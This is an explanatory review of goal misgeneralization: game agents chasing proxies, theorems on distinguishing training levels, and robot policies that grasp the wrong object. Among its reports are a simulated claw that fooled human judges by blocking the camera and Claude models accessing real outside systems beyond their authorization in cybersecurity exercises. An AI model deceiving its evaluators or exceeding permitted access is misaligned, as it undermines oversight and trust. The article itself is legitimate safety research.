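# Unmodeled features of deployment environments as triggers for misgeneralized AI goals

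## What it means for a missing feature to expose a wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI system meets situations unlike those it was trained in and keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. A single difference from training can be enough to trigger the failure. Often it is a difference nobody thought about, involving a feature that never varied during training or that the designers left out or described wrongly.

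The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent still got past the obstacles but mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level.

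The agent had learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that scores the program's behavior with a number called the reward. In CoinRun, touching the coin earns 10 and everything else earns 0. This process produces a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes (here, the pixels on the screen) into its next action. A system's training environment consists of the situations in which rewards or examples shape its behavior, and its deployment environment consists of those in which people use it. The levels with the moved coin stand in for deployment.

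The designers' intended goal was for the agent to get the coin. Reaching the right-hand end is a proxy goal, a different goal that earns about as much reward in training. As long as the coin was at that end, any run that achieved one goal also achieved the other. The coin's position is an unmodeled feature, something true of deployment that training held constant, left out or described wrongly. It is also a trigger, because changing it makes the system act on the wrong goal.

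Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and also tested the agent with the coin made invisible. Its average reward hardly changed, so the coins it picked up were evidently ones it happened to hit on its way to the end. The failure went away when the researchers varied the coin's position somewhat during training, so the game itself was not too hard for the agent.

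### When a proxy can take over

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that they consider necessary. First, the training environment must be varied enough to teach robust skills, because otherwise reinforcement learning tends to produce a memorized sequence of moves that fails as soon as anything changes. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. Because the policy scored well in training, whatever goal it appears to follow must have correlated with reward there.

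These conditions are easy to meet, since most real tasks call for varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. But meeting both does not guarantee the failure, because a policy that had learned to go for the coin would have scored just as well. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), if the training situations are compatible with two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues either one in other situations. Which one it pursues depends on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm, which are their built-in tendencies to favor some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to have an advantage, because a proxy may rest on simpler features than the intended goal or be denser, meaning that the agent makes visible progress on it more often.

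There is now some evidence about what affects which goal an agent learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular color and shape in small mazes, some on one target and some on two in succession. They then recorded which object each agent reached first in mazes containing two. Conspicuous features drove the choice, and shape generally mattered more than color. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, even when the first target's features were irrelevant to the second task. Two agents with the same final reward can therefore have different goals in deployment because of what they learned earlier. The mazes are deliberately simple, and the ranking of shape over color may well not hold for other kinds of system.

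The proxy does not have to match the reward perfectly, either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies training that includes a few distinguishing situations, where pursuing the proxy goal does badly by the intended one, such as a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle. Suppose these situations make up a share α of training, and the return (the total reward from a run, with later rewards counting for less) is scaled from 0 to 1. A policy that always follows the proxy loses nothing in the other situations and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average return is at most α below that of the best possible policy.

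Real training stops short of the exact optimum, within some margin ε. If α is no larger than ε, the proxy-following policy's average reward falls within that margin, so training can stop there. Now suppose that distinguishing situations make up a much larger share β of deployment, and that following the proxy in them can lose more than C in reward. The average loss can then exceed β times C. A policy that loses a hundredth of the score in training could therefore lose most of it in deployment. The theorem establishes that such a policy is possible, but how likely training is to find it again depends on inductive bias.

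### Reading a goal off behavior

Nobody can open up a policy and find its goal written down, so the working definitions start from what the system does. Shah and colleagues ask for three things:

1. The system behaves well in the training setting and badly in the new one, with no further training in between.
2. It has clear skills that it visibly retains in the new setting.
3. An observer can attribute a goal to it there, meaning that at some non-trivial task it scores close to the best possible.

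The CoinRun agent meets every criterion, since it misses coins, clears obstacles and is very good at getting to the end of the level. The third criterion includes the word "non-trivial" because any behavior is optimal for the goal of behaving in exactly that way, so the criterion would exclude nothing without that restriction.

A "goal" in this sense is a description of behavior. According to Shah and colleagues, it requires no internal representation of the goal and no "desire" to pursue it. Several descriptions may fit equally well. The CoinRun agent might have been moving right or heading for a tall wall, and a further test with a wall it could pass through favored the first reading. Such descriptions can still help predict behavior. Brown and Young's training did not require their agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar pairs of objects. Yet when they fitted a single score to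 each object for each agent, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

Langosco and colleagues express the same idea by comparing two explanations for a policy's path through its environment. The first is that the path comes from an agent, which acts to increase some reward function. The second is that it comes from a "device", a fixed rule that maps observations to actions without any objective. They compute the probability of the path under each explanation, averaged over all candidate reward functions for the agent and all candidate rules for the device. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

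The researchers tested the formula on a 20-by-20 grid. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent to paths that went efficiently to the target's former location, and 0.07 to paths that wandered at random until they happened to hit a memorized route. The researchers constructed these paths themselves instead of taking them from trained policies, so the test shows little more than that the formula can sort clear cases. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so in practice evaluators have to rely on judgment and well-chosen tests.

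The two definitions can classify a case differently because Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task well. Langosco and colleagues allow that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed place might not recognize it elsewhere, which would seem to make the problem one of perception. Under the stricter definition, this failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if brief tuning could redirect the agent to coins in other places. An agent that would have to learn from scratch what a coin looks like lacks the required capability. Borderline cases like this are a good reason to treat the account of capability as provisional, as Shah and colleagues do.

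### Wrong goals, lost skills and wrong rewards

Two other failures can produce equally disappointing results. The first is a capability failure, in which the system loses its competence in the new situation and achieves nothing coherent. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in a set order in a three-dimensional world. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which no coherent goal would explain.

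In reward misspecification, the reward is wrong, so bad behavior scores well. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball while people judged its attempts through a camera. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, and the judges rewarded it. Such stories are common enough that Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) devote a category of the anecdotes in *AI Finds A Way* to systems that do what a task literally specifies but not what it was meant to achieve.

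Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization by looking at the score under the original reward. The claw scores highly because the reward is at fault. The CoinRun agent scores poorly on the moved-coin levels, where the reward for touching the coin is still what the designers meant. The test works less well when both things go wrong at once. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then generalize badly even from that goal.

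A gap in the simulation can also make the reward wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a simulated assembly task in which the success check credits a part for reaching the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. An evaluator who finds an unmodeled feature therefore does not yet know what kind of failure it causes.

The kind of failure matters because different kinds need different repairs. According to *Physical AI*, a delayed command requires calibrating the interface between software and hardware, and a material that bends when the simulator treats it as rigid requires a better model. When the robot correctly executes an action that is wrong for the task, it needs new supervision.

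The wrong repair may even do harm. Ngo and colleagues consider a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what its actions will lead to and one that evaluates those outcomes. Better predictions would normally reduce capability failures, but if the evaluating part is biased, they only make the system more effective at reaching the wrong outcome. Langosco and colleagues similarly argue that incompetence causes accidents, whereas a capable system with a wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad states.

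### Four ways a feature can go unmodeled

Some features are present in the training environment but **held constant in training**. The coin's position is one example, and a small change to the level generator makes it vary. Shah and colleagues imagine a less artificial case, in which an assistant learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and had always booked restaurants. "Book a restaurant" and "arrange the meeting the way she prefers" called for the same action throughout training because there was no pandemic. Once developers notice such a feature, they can often train on other values of it, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume in their proposed remedy. Noticing it is harder, because training results don't show the effect of a feature that never varies.

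Developers often train robots in simulation, but no simulator reproduces the world completely. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these discrepancies, lists wear, heat and the drop in a battery's voltage under load among the things that simulators usually omit. It also lists safety mechanisms that engineers add only to the physical robot, such as virtual walls. Developers can't vary these features in simulation until someone adds them to the simulator.

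Most of these omissions seem more likely to make the robot less competent than to reveal a wrong goal. A weak battery, for example, makes a movement fall short whatever the movement was for. Simulated people are more worrying. Simulators typically reduce them to agents with preset movements and basic reactions, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy could exploit these mistaken assumptions. If simulated people always stepped aside, for instance, a robot could earn its reward without learning to give way.

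A feature may be present even though the system was told it was absent. Language models receive much of their information about a situation as text, which can be false. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. In all four, Claude was told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. That live connection was the unmodeled feature. It is less clear whether it exposed a wrong goal, because Anthropic judged the models' behavior reckless and their reading of the evidence biased, but found that they pursued no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

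A system's own actions can introduce the feature that was missing from its earlier experience. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. The agent learns continuously, with no separate test phase. While it was unskilled, trees were plentiful and every gain in chopping speed increased its reward, so its experience fitted "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" equally well. In most copies of the environment, it then became skilled enough to clear the forest, and it earned almost nothing for a long period before it learned to hold back. A test that ended when the agent's reward peaked would have missed this failure.

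An evaluator, who examines a system before release, tries to find the missing feature before users do. The evaluator works out what the training environment fixed, omitted or misdescribed, puts the missing feature into a test, and watches which goal the system then follows. The number of candidates is practically unlimited. Shah and colleagues mention the absence of a major world war and the price of clean water among the things that stay fixed throughout training, and they leave open what fraction of such features would cause trouble if they changed. The fraction cannot be estimated from their examples, because they designed many of them to fail. Developers do not reliably find the dangerous combinations first, either. Before its four incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its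 scope. It has since added tests for this, and it thinks other gaps probably remain.

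## Game and gridworld agents

In a small game, researchers can leave a chosen feature out of training, add it afterwards and watch what the trained agent does. Besides CoinRun, four such experiments make up much of the direct evidence for goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues ran one, Keys and Chests, and Shah and colleagues reported the other three. All four date from 2022 and used agents that are tiny compared with the systems of 2026, but the field still relies on work from that year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains goal misgeneralization using the CoinRun agent that ignored the moved coin.

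### Objects that stop being useful

Keys and Chests is a maze in which the agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest. Only opening a chest earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Keys were scarce, so collecting every reachable key was nearly the right strategy. The test mazes reversed the ratio, so half the keys were useless. The agent still routinely went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest.

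The unmodeled feature is a surplus of keys, and the proxy goal is to collect as many keys as possible while occasionally opening a chest. The researchers suggest that the agent may have learned this proxy partly because it makes progress on keys more often than on chests.

Average return was much lower in the test mazes than in training. This is weak evidence by itself, because the number of chests an agent can open is limited by whichever is scarcer, keys or chests, so the maximum return may differ between the two sets of mazes. The agent's detours for useless keys are stronger evidence of a wrong goal. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode (a single run of the game) trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. This looks like a perceptual mistake combined with a wrong goal, since an agent with no interest in spare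 keys would have had little reason to chase their icons.

In Monster Gridworld, changing only the length of the game produces a similar failure. The agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. It gets a reward of 1 for each apple and −1 for running into a monster without a shield. Shields give no reward, but when a monster hits an agent carrying one, both the monster and the shield disappear. The monsters chase the agent and have a 20% chance each turn of moving twice, so the agent cannot outrun them for long. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

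Shah and colleagues trained some agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, and then tested them on 200-step episodes, in which trained agents often destroy all the monsters. The missing feature is a grid without monsters, and the proxy goal is to collect shields whether or not anything threatens the agent. The 25-step agents kept collecting more shields than agents trained on 200-step episodes, and they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced some time without monsters and behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents. Once the monsters were gone, both of these groups picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. The results are averages over eight trained agents for each episode length, with 100 test episodes per agent.

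The 25-step agents had enough information to tell the two goals apart, because they had earned reward from apples and never from shields. But preferring shields reduced their reward very little in 25 steps, so training did little to correct that preference.

The failure was also partial. The 25-step agents did not ignore apples altogether, and Shah and colleagues place them in the middle of a range that runs from pursuing the intended goal to always preferring shields. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, even the agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than a hypothetical agent that could not see it, which hints that their failure was partial too.

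### A shortage the agent causes itself

In Tree Gridworld, the environment in which an agent that learns continuously cuts down its own forest, the missing feature is scarcity. The grid is 10 by 10 and starts with ten trees, each worth 1 when chopped. When *n* trees are standing and *n* is below ten, the chance that a new one appears is

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(1 + 10)).

The chance of a new tree growing is about 29% with nine trees left and about 9% with one, but only one in a million with none. Almost all of the penalty for overcutting therefore comes from chopping the last tree. An unskilled agent rarely chops anything and never incurs this penalty, so nothing corrects the proxy goal of chopping as fast as possible.

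Shah and colleagues tracked the change by testing the agent at various points in training with the number of trees held fixed. They scored it on a scale where 0 roughly matches random movement and 1 a policy that always heads for trees. Around the time of the collapse, the agent still went after trees when only one to three remained. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave those alone. Eventually it held back when six or fewer trees remained, and most copies of the environment kept between six and nine. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the forest never came back, so the agent could not correct itself.

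This is weaker evidence of a wrong goal than Monster Gridworld. An agent that aimed for a steady supply of wood but had never encountered an empty forest might also have cut down the last tree. A wrong goal and a wrong expectation about regrowth explain the behavior equally well.

### A partner who leads the wrong way

The researchers designed the two gridworlds to produce failures, but they found the partner-following agent in a system that another team had built to study how agents learn from one another. This is the same sphere-visiting agent that got stuck when they flipped its view. It must visit five colored locations, in an order that changes every episode, in a 32-by-32-meter simulated world with obstacles. The agent gains reward for a correct visit and loses reward for an incorrect one. During training it often had a partner, a scripted bot that visited the locations in the right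 order and could disappear partway through, so copying the partner and remembering the route worked very well.

The training environment did not include variation in the partner's reliability. In the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to an incorrect location next, and they stopped partners from disappearing. The agent kept following its partner and losing reward. It finished well below zero, whereas an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. Its skill at avoiding obstacles and keeping up with the partner made the result worse.

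The agent received its past reward as part of its observations, so it could in principle have noticed that it was going to the wrong places. It is less clear whether the agent could have worked out the correct order without help. Shah and colleagues credit it with being able to cross the terrain and imitate another agent, but their stricter definition also requires that the agent be capable of the intended task. Training did not reward the agent for following its partner, but it did include a side task of predicting where the partner was, which probably made the partner a prominent feature and may have encouraged the proxy.

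### Distinguishing levels and the first theorem

In these experiments, the critical feature was absent or very rare in training. A developer who has thought of a feature can include some examples of it, and then needs to know how many are enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this question for games made up of many levels, where a level is one complete layout. They sort the levels by whether training in them can discourage the proxy goal:

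- In a **non-distinguishing level**, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal.
- In a **distinguishing level**, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than some amount C.

Their simplest example is a mouse that should find a piece of cheese in a maze but may learn to go to the top left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, both goals have the same shortest route, and the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is somewhere else within reach, the mouse could go to the corner and stay there, so the level is distinguishing. Moving the cheese does not always make a level distinguishing, because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7% of the levels where it is placed randomly. Every policy then scores zero, and the level provides no reason to prefer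 the cheese to the corner.

The first theorem concerns training that maximizes average return over a fixed mix of levels. Training may stop short of the best average return by up to a tolerance ε. If the share α of distinguishing levels in the mix is no larger than ε, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal on every level still counts as near-optimal.

The proof constructs such a policy. The policy acts optimally for the proxy in every level, and in each distinguishing level it picks a proxy-optimal behavior that loses more than C.

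Suppose that returns range from 0 to 1, that 1% of training levels are distinguishing (α = 0.01), and that training ends once a policy is within 0.02 of the best average return (ε = 0.02). A policy that follows the proxy and loses at least 0.8 in each distinguishing level then has an average training loss between 0.008 and 0.01, at most half the tolerance. If deployment consists entirely of distinguishing levels, the same policy loses at least 0.8 on average.

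A larger share of distinguishing levels in training lowers the limit on how much a policy can lose in them. If that share is α, a policy within ε of the best average return can lose at most ε/α, on average, in those levels. With ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.4 when α is 5% and 0.2 when it is 10%. At 1% the limit is 2, which is more than a policy can lose, so it rules nothing out. The limit applies in deployment only if the distinguishing levels there resemble the ones in training.

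At the other extreme, the share is zero for any feature that training holds constant. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that even perfect optimization would not rule out a fully capable agent with the wrong goal if that goal and the intended one have exactly the same optimal policies in every training situation.

Both results show what can happen, but not how likely it is. The tolerance is part of the model, so a developer cannot look it up and would need to run an experiment to find out how many distinguishing levels a given agent needs.

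### Measured thresholds

Domain randomization, the usual way to train on many levels, draws each new batch of levels at random from a fixed mix. Langosco and colleagues used it in CoinRun, varying the share of levels with a randomly placed coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used it in three mazes on 13-by-13 grids, with shares of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, as well as 0% and 100%. The three were the corner maze, a maze in which the cheese normally sits on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones.

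| Game | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed in training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reach the end of the level | 2% greatly improves behavior, and more helps further | Langosco and colleagues |
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top left corner | About 10% | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | About 10% | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | About 1% | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |

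Below these shares, the maze agents still did well in ordinary levels. In levels that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy, they scored poorly on the goal and well on the proxy, as expected if they had learned the wrong goal rather than lost skill. The measurement is less direct for Keys and Chests, where the researchers used the average number of keys the agent carried as a stand-in for a proxy score.

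The CoinRun figure is not strictly comparable with the rest. Langosco and colleagues did not try any share between zero and 2%, so a smaller share might also have helped. They also used a different game, in which the agent sees colored images instead of a grid of yes-or-no values.

### Why the thresholds differ

Cheese on a Dish has the lowest threshold, probably in part because pursuing the wrong goal loses more reward there than in the other two mazes. Taking the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish first gets nothing. In the other two mazes, an agent can pursue the proxy for a while and still earn something. The return shrinks by 0.1% for every step of delay, so reaching a chest 50 steps late reduces its value by about 5%, provided the agent gets there before the 128-step limit. By the logic of the theorem, a small loss per level has to occur in more levels before it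 exceeds the tolerance. This explanation is an inference from the rules of the games, and the experiments did not isolate the effect.

How easy a feature is to learn probably matters too. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), reinforcement-learning agents had to find the odd one out among several objects. Agents trained on reward alone tended to fixate on easy shortcuts that did not fully solve the task. Position may be such a shortcut in the corner maze. The dish and the cheese move from level to level, but the corner is always in the same place, so a mouse can learn to reach it without learning to recognize anything.

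Such a proxy can be persistent. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, where the cheese was in the upper right corner, they widened the region in which it could appear during training, and the agent kept using location until the region was quite large. Shah and colleagues found that much less variation was enough in CoinRun, where agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. The layout of the games may account for the difference. An agent running to the right in CoinRun comes near the coin wherever it is, so a habit of picking it up in the last fifth is useful throughout the level, whereas a mouse on its way to a corner may never pass the cheese.

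The 1% threshold also depends partly on how the agent's input represents the dish. The cheese and the dish are otherwise symmetrical, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the proxy an advantage by showing the dish's position in six layers of the input and the cheese's in only one. When they used a single layer for each, ordinary training was fairly robust even with a very small share of distinguishing levels.

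In a second maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, favoring color over shape. Brown and Young found the opposite tendency in their mazes. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the original preference largely to the red, green and blue channels that make up the image. A yellow object appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent that has learned to look for its target in the green channel will find the gem but not the red line. Retraining an agent can change which channel it relies on, so the apparent preference for color may be an accident of a particular training run.

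Two parts of the same agent can learn different proxies. The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Both trained on the same levels and shared most of their visual processing. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images and found that its estimates were highest at the end of the level, with or without a coin in view. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going right in all 114 trials.

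An easy feature can also interfere with learning a harder one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes a small neural network that must learn a rule combining two inputs, while a simpler feature in the data happens to correlate with the answer. The simple feature eventually suppresses the real rule, and it is certain to dominate when the correlation is at its maximum. The proof covers a classification problem, so it does not transfer directly to game-playing agents, but Brown and Young observed something similar in their two-stage training. When the second target shared a feature with the first, agents valued the second target's new feature much less than they did without the overlap.

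Neural networks can learn something from very few examples. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) found that one to three images containing an artificial pattern, among 50,000 or more, could be enough for an image classifier to associate the pattern with a class. Each of those images came with a label, so the network received direct feedback on it. In the mazes, by contrast, the mouse gets feedback about misplaced cheese only if it happens to reach the cheese, and by then it may already have a habit that works in most levels.

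Longer training can partly make up for a shortage of distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first trained their agents in Cheese on a Dish for 200 million steps. When they continued training, agents with 0.1% of distinguishing levels gradually stopped going for the dish. This fits the theorem, since more training should reduce the tolerance. The benefit shrank with smaller shares of these levels, and even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not solve the problem.

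## Robot arms and driverless cars

A robot policy may make the CoinRun agent's mistake even when a written instruction states its goal. Many recent policies, called vision-language-action models, receive such instructions. They start as networks that have learned to connect pictures with text. Developers then train them on recorded demonstrations to turn camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the milk", into movements of a robot arm. This training favors whatever reproduces the demonstrated movements, so a policy learns to use the instruction only if it needs it to reproduce them.

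### Scenes that give the task away

In much of the training data, each scene appears with only one task, so a policy that recognizes the scene can imitate the demonstration without using the instruction. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) attributes this to narrow, fragmented datasets and argues that more data helps only if it adds the relevant variation.

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure how much a dataset gives away. Their "scene entropy" is the uncertainty about the task that remains for someone who already knows the scene:

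H = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

Here p(s) is the share of demonstrations from scene s, and p(t | s) is the share of those that show task t. One task per scene gives 0 bits, and 16 equally common tasks per scene give 4 bits.

LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that has become the standard benchmark for these policies, scores 0.88 bits. Nearly all of this comes from the Goal suite, one of four, whose ten tasks share a scene and so contribute a quarter of log₂ 10, or 0.83 bits. In the other three suites, the scene almost completely determines the task.

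The policies learned to depend on language where the training data required it. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran several policies with no instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 98.2% of trials in LIBERO's Object suite, but in only 10.0% in the Goal suite. For π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, the figures were 56.6% and 10.2%. With instructions, both policies succeeded about 98% of the time in both suites.

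### Asking for a different object

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how robot policies behave when the scene and the instruction conflict. They kept the scene and the arm's starting position fixed and changed the instruction to name another visible object within the arm's reach. They tested four policies in LIBERO's Object suite. π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 are vision-language-action models, while FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. They also tested two of the four policies on a real arm in six scenes.

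| Setting | Policy | Completed the task with the requested object | Completed the task with the old object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| Real arm | π0.5 | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| Real arm | GR00T N1.7 | 3.3% | 90.8% |

These results are strong evidence of a wrong goal, because the arm successfully located, grasped and delivered an object, but it was the one from the old instruction. The unmodeled feature is a second task in a familiar scene, and the proxy goal is to do whatever the demonstrations in that scene showed.

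Lack of skill with the requested object is unlikely to explain the policies' behavior in simulation, because the training data included every object. It may partly explain the real-world results. In those trials, π0.5 went for the requested object 10.8% of the time and completed the task 5.8% of the time, so nearly half of these attempts failed, compared with fewer than one in ten attempts on the old object. However, there were few attempts on the requested object.

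An experiment by Fang and colleagues also suggests that the policies had skills they were not using. The researchers gave three policies new instructions in familiar scenes, then repeated the test without the object from the trained task. Average success doubled from 20% to 40%, so the familiar object had evidently been drawing the arm away from tasks it could do.

Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activity of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The probes identified the newly requested object almost perfectly, even though the new instruction rarely determined what the arm did. The networks therefore do not lose the object's name altogether. The finding is modest, however, because the probes used the activity at the words of the instruction, which include the name.

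Other measurements may explain why the name had so little influence. In the real-world scenes, the instruction accounted for 9.7% of the measured contribution to π0.5's actions and 13.5% of the contribution to GR00T N1.7's. Camera images and the arm's state accounted for the rest. Training on the robot tasks had also made π0.5's internal representation of instructions depend more on the scene and less on the requested object. Jiang and colleagues report that these patterns accompany the failure but do not claim that the patterns cause it.

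### Objects that move, change or disappear

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, kept the instruction and altered the scene. They point out that LIBERO tests policies on the same tasks they trained on, with barely visible changes in where the objects start. Policies that scored above 90% on the original benchmark fell to zero under some of the researchers' changes:

- **Replaced.** When a can of alphabet soup took the place of the salad dressing, the arm picked up the soup.
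- **Removed.** When the salad dressing was absent, the arm went to its usual place and closed on empty air.
- **Moved.** The arm went to the object's old position. Success fell to zero once the displacement passed 0.2 of the simulator's units for π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) and OpenVLA, and about 0.4 for π0.5.

Grasping the soup looks like a wrong goal, because the arm did something competent with the wrong object. Grasping at air achieves nothing, so it is better classed as a loss of skill. A memorized movement would explain both, and would make the policy resemble the "device" in Langosco and colleagues' definition, a fixed rule with no objective. The policies could also put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks, but failed when the researchers combined them. This too suggests that the policies had memorized movements.

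Some changes probably disrupt a robot's skill without affecting which object it chooses. In *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), moving the camera cut π0's success rate from 94.2% to 15.8%, and changing the arm's starting pose cut it to 6.6%. Changing the background lowered it only to 78.5%.

Failures with moved objects are harder to classify, because success rates do not show whether the arm lost the ability to reach the object or went somewhere else for another reason. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, therefore recorded where the gripper first closed. When they swapped the requested object with another, five of the six policies they tested closed the gripper almost exclusively at the requested object's old position, where the other object now stood. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the requested object in 42 of 200 trials.

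The researchers also kept the scene unchanged and asked for a different object, much as Jiang and colleagues had done. Three policies went to the object from the scene's original task. The three π models mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood in training, so the instruction did affect them, but only by changing which remembered location they went to.

This may be compatible with Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 went for the scene's old object in 86.5% of simulated trials, though the two results seem to conflict. If the old object now stands in the requested object's usual place, an arm that goes to that place will pick up the old object. Jiang and colleagues' figures do not show whether the arm was going for the old object or for the requested object's usual place.

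Zhang and colleagues blocked parts of π0.5's network to test whether it could locate a moved object at all. The instruction can influence the arm through the image, by helping the network find the named object, or it can affect the movements directly. By a stricter count that excluded ambiguous cases, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. When the objects were in their original places, the policy still reached the target in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked. The direct route was therefore almost unnecessary in training scenes, but it sent the arm to the wrong place once the object moved.

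The researchers then strengthened the route through the image and suppressed the direct one. In the Object suite with moved objects, π0.5's rate of reaching the target rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and its task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. It reached the milk in 46 of 50 trials, up from 0. Because the researchers did not retrain the policy, these gains are unusually good evidence that it was already capable of the intended task.

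The adjustment did not help at all with the barbecue sauce. The network's attention showed little preference for that bottle when the instruction named it, so this failure looks perceptual. The same policy may therefore return the arm to an object's old place because of a wrong goal in one case and a perceptual problem in another.

Guo and colleagues gave each policy an intent score, for whether it selects the right object or action, and a separate execution score, for whether it carries that out. They trained nine policies on scenes with up to 16 tasks each (a scene entropy of 3.78 bits), so the policies could not do well without the instruction. When the researchers withheld it, π0.5's intent score on spatial tasks fell from 99.1% to 16.0%.

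Even so, swapping the objects' positions cut π0.5's intent score on these tasks to 45.5%, and π0's from 98.2% to zero. Training had made the instruction necessary but had not taught the policies to find objects after a swap. The execution score of π0.5 was 43.8%, so it usually completed the task when it chose the correct object. GR00T N1.6 also got worse at execution, scoring 23.7% on intent and 5.8% on execution when objects swapped places in tasks about color, size and shape.

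### When the right action is to do nothing

An instruction can also name an object that is not there. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) trained policies on 2,000 demonstrations with a real robot arm. Each scene contained one grocery item and a bin, and the instruction always named that item. "Put the named item in the bin" and "put whatever is on the table in the bin" were therefore the same task throughout training.

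The researchers then put one item on the table and asked for another. For almost every mismatched pair, π0, π0.5 and a variant called π0-FAST still picked up the item at high rates, often in more than 75% of trials. In a further test, π0.5 correctly left the item alone in at most about 40% of trials, and the other policies did so in only 10% to 15%.

This is a competent grasp of the wrong object, so it shows the usual signs of a wrong goal. Holding still requires no motor skill, but it does require comparing the name with the object, which the policies may never have learned to do. Adding other items to the table cut their success rate to below 10%. In one test with five unfamiliar items, π0 succeeded in 11% of trials, whereas reliably grasping one of the five at random would have succeeded in 20%. Clutter probably interfered with the grasp as well as the choice of object.

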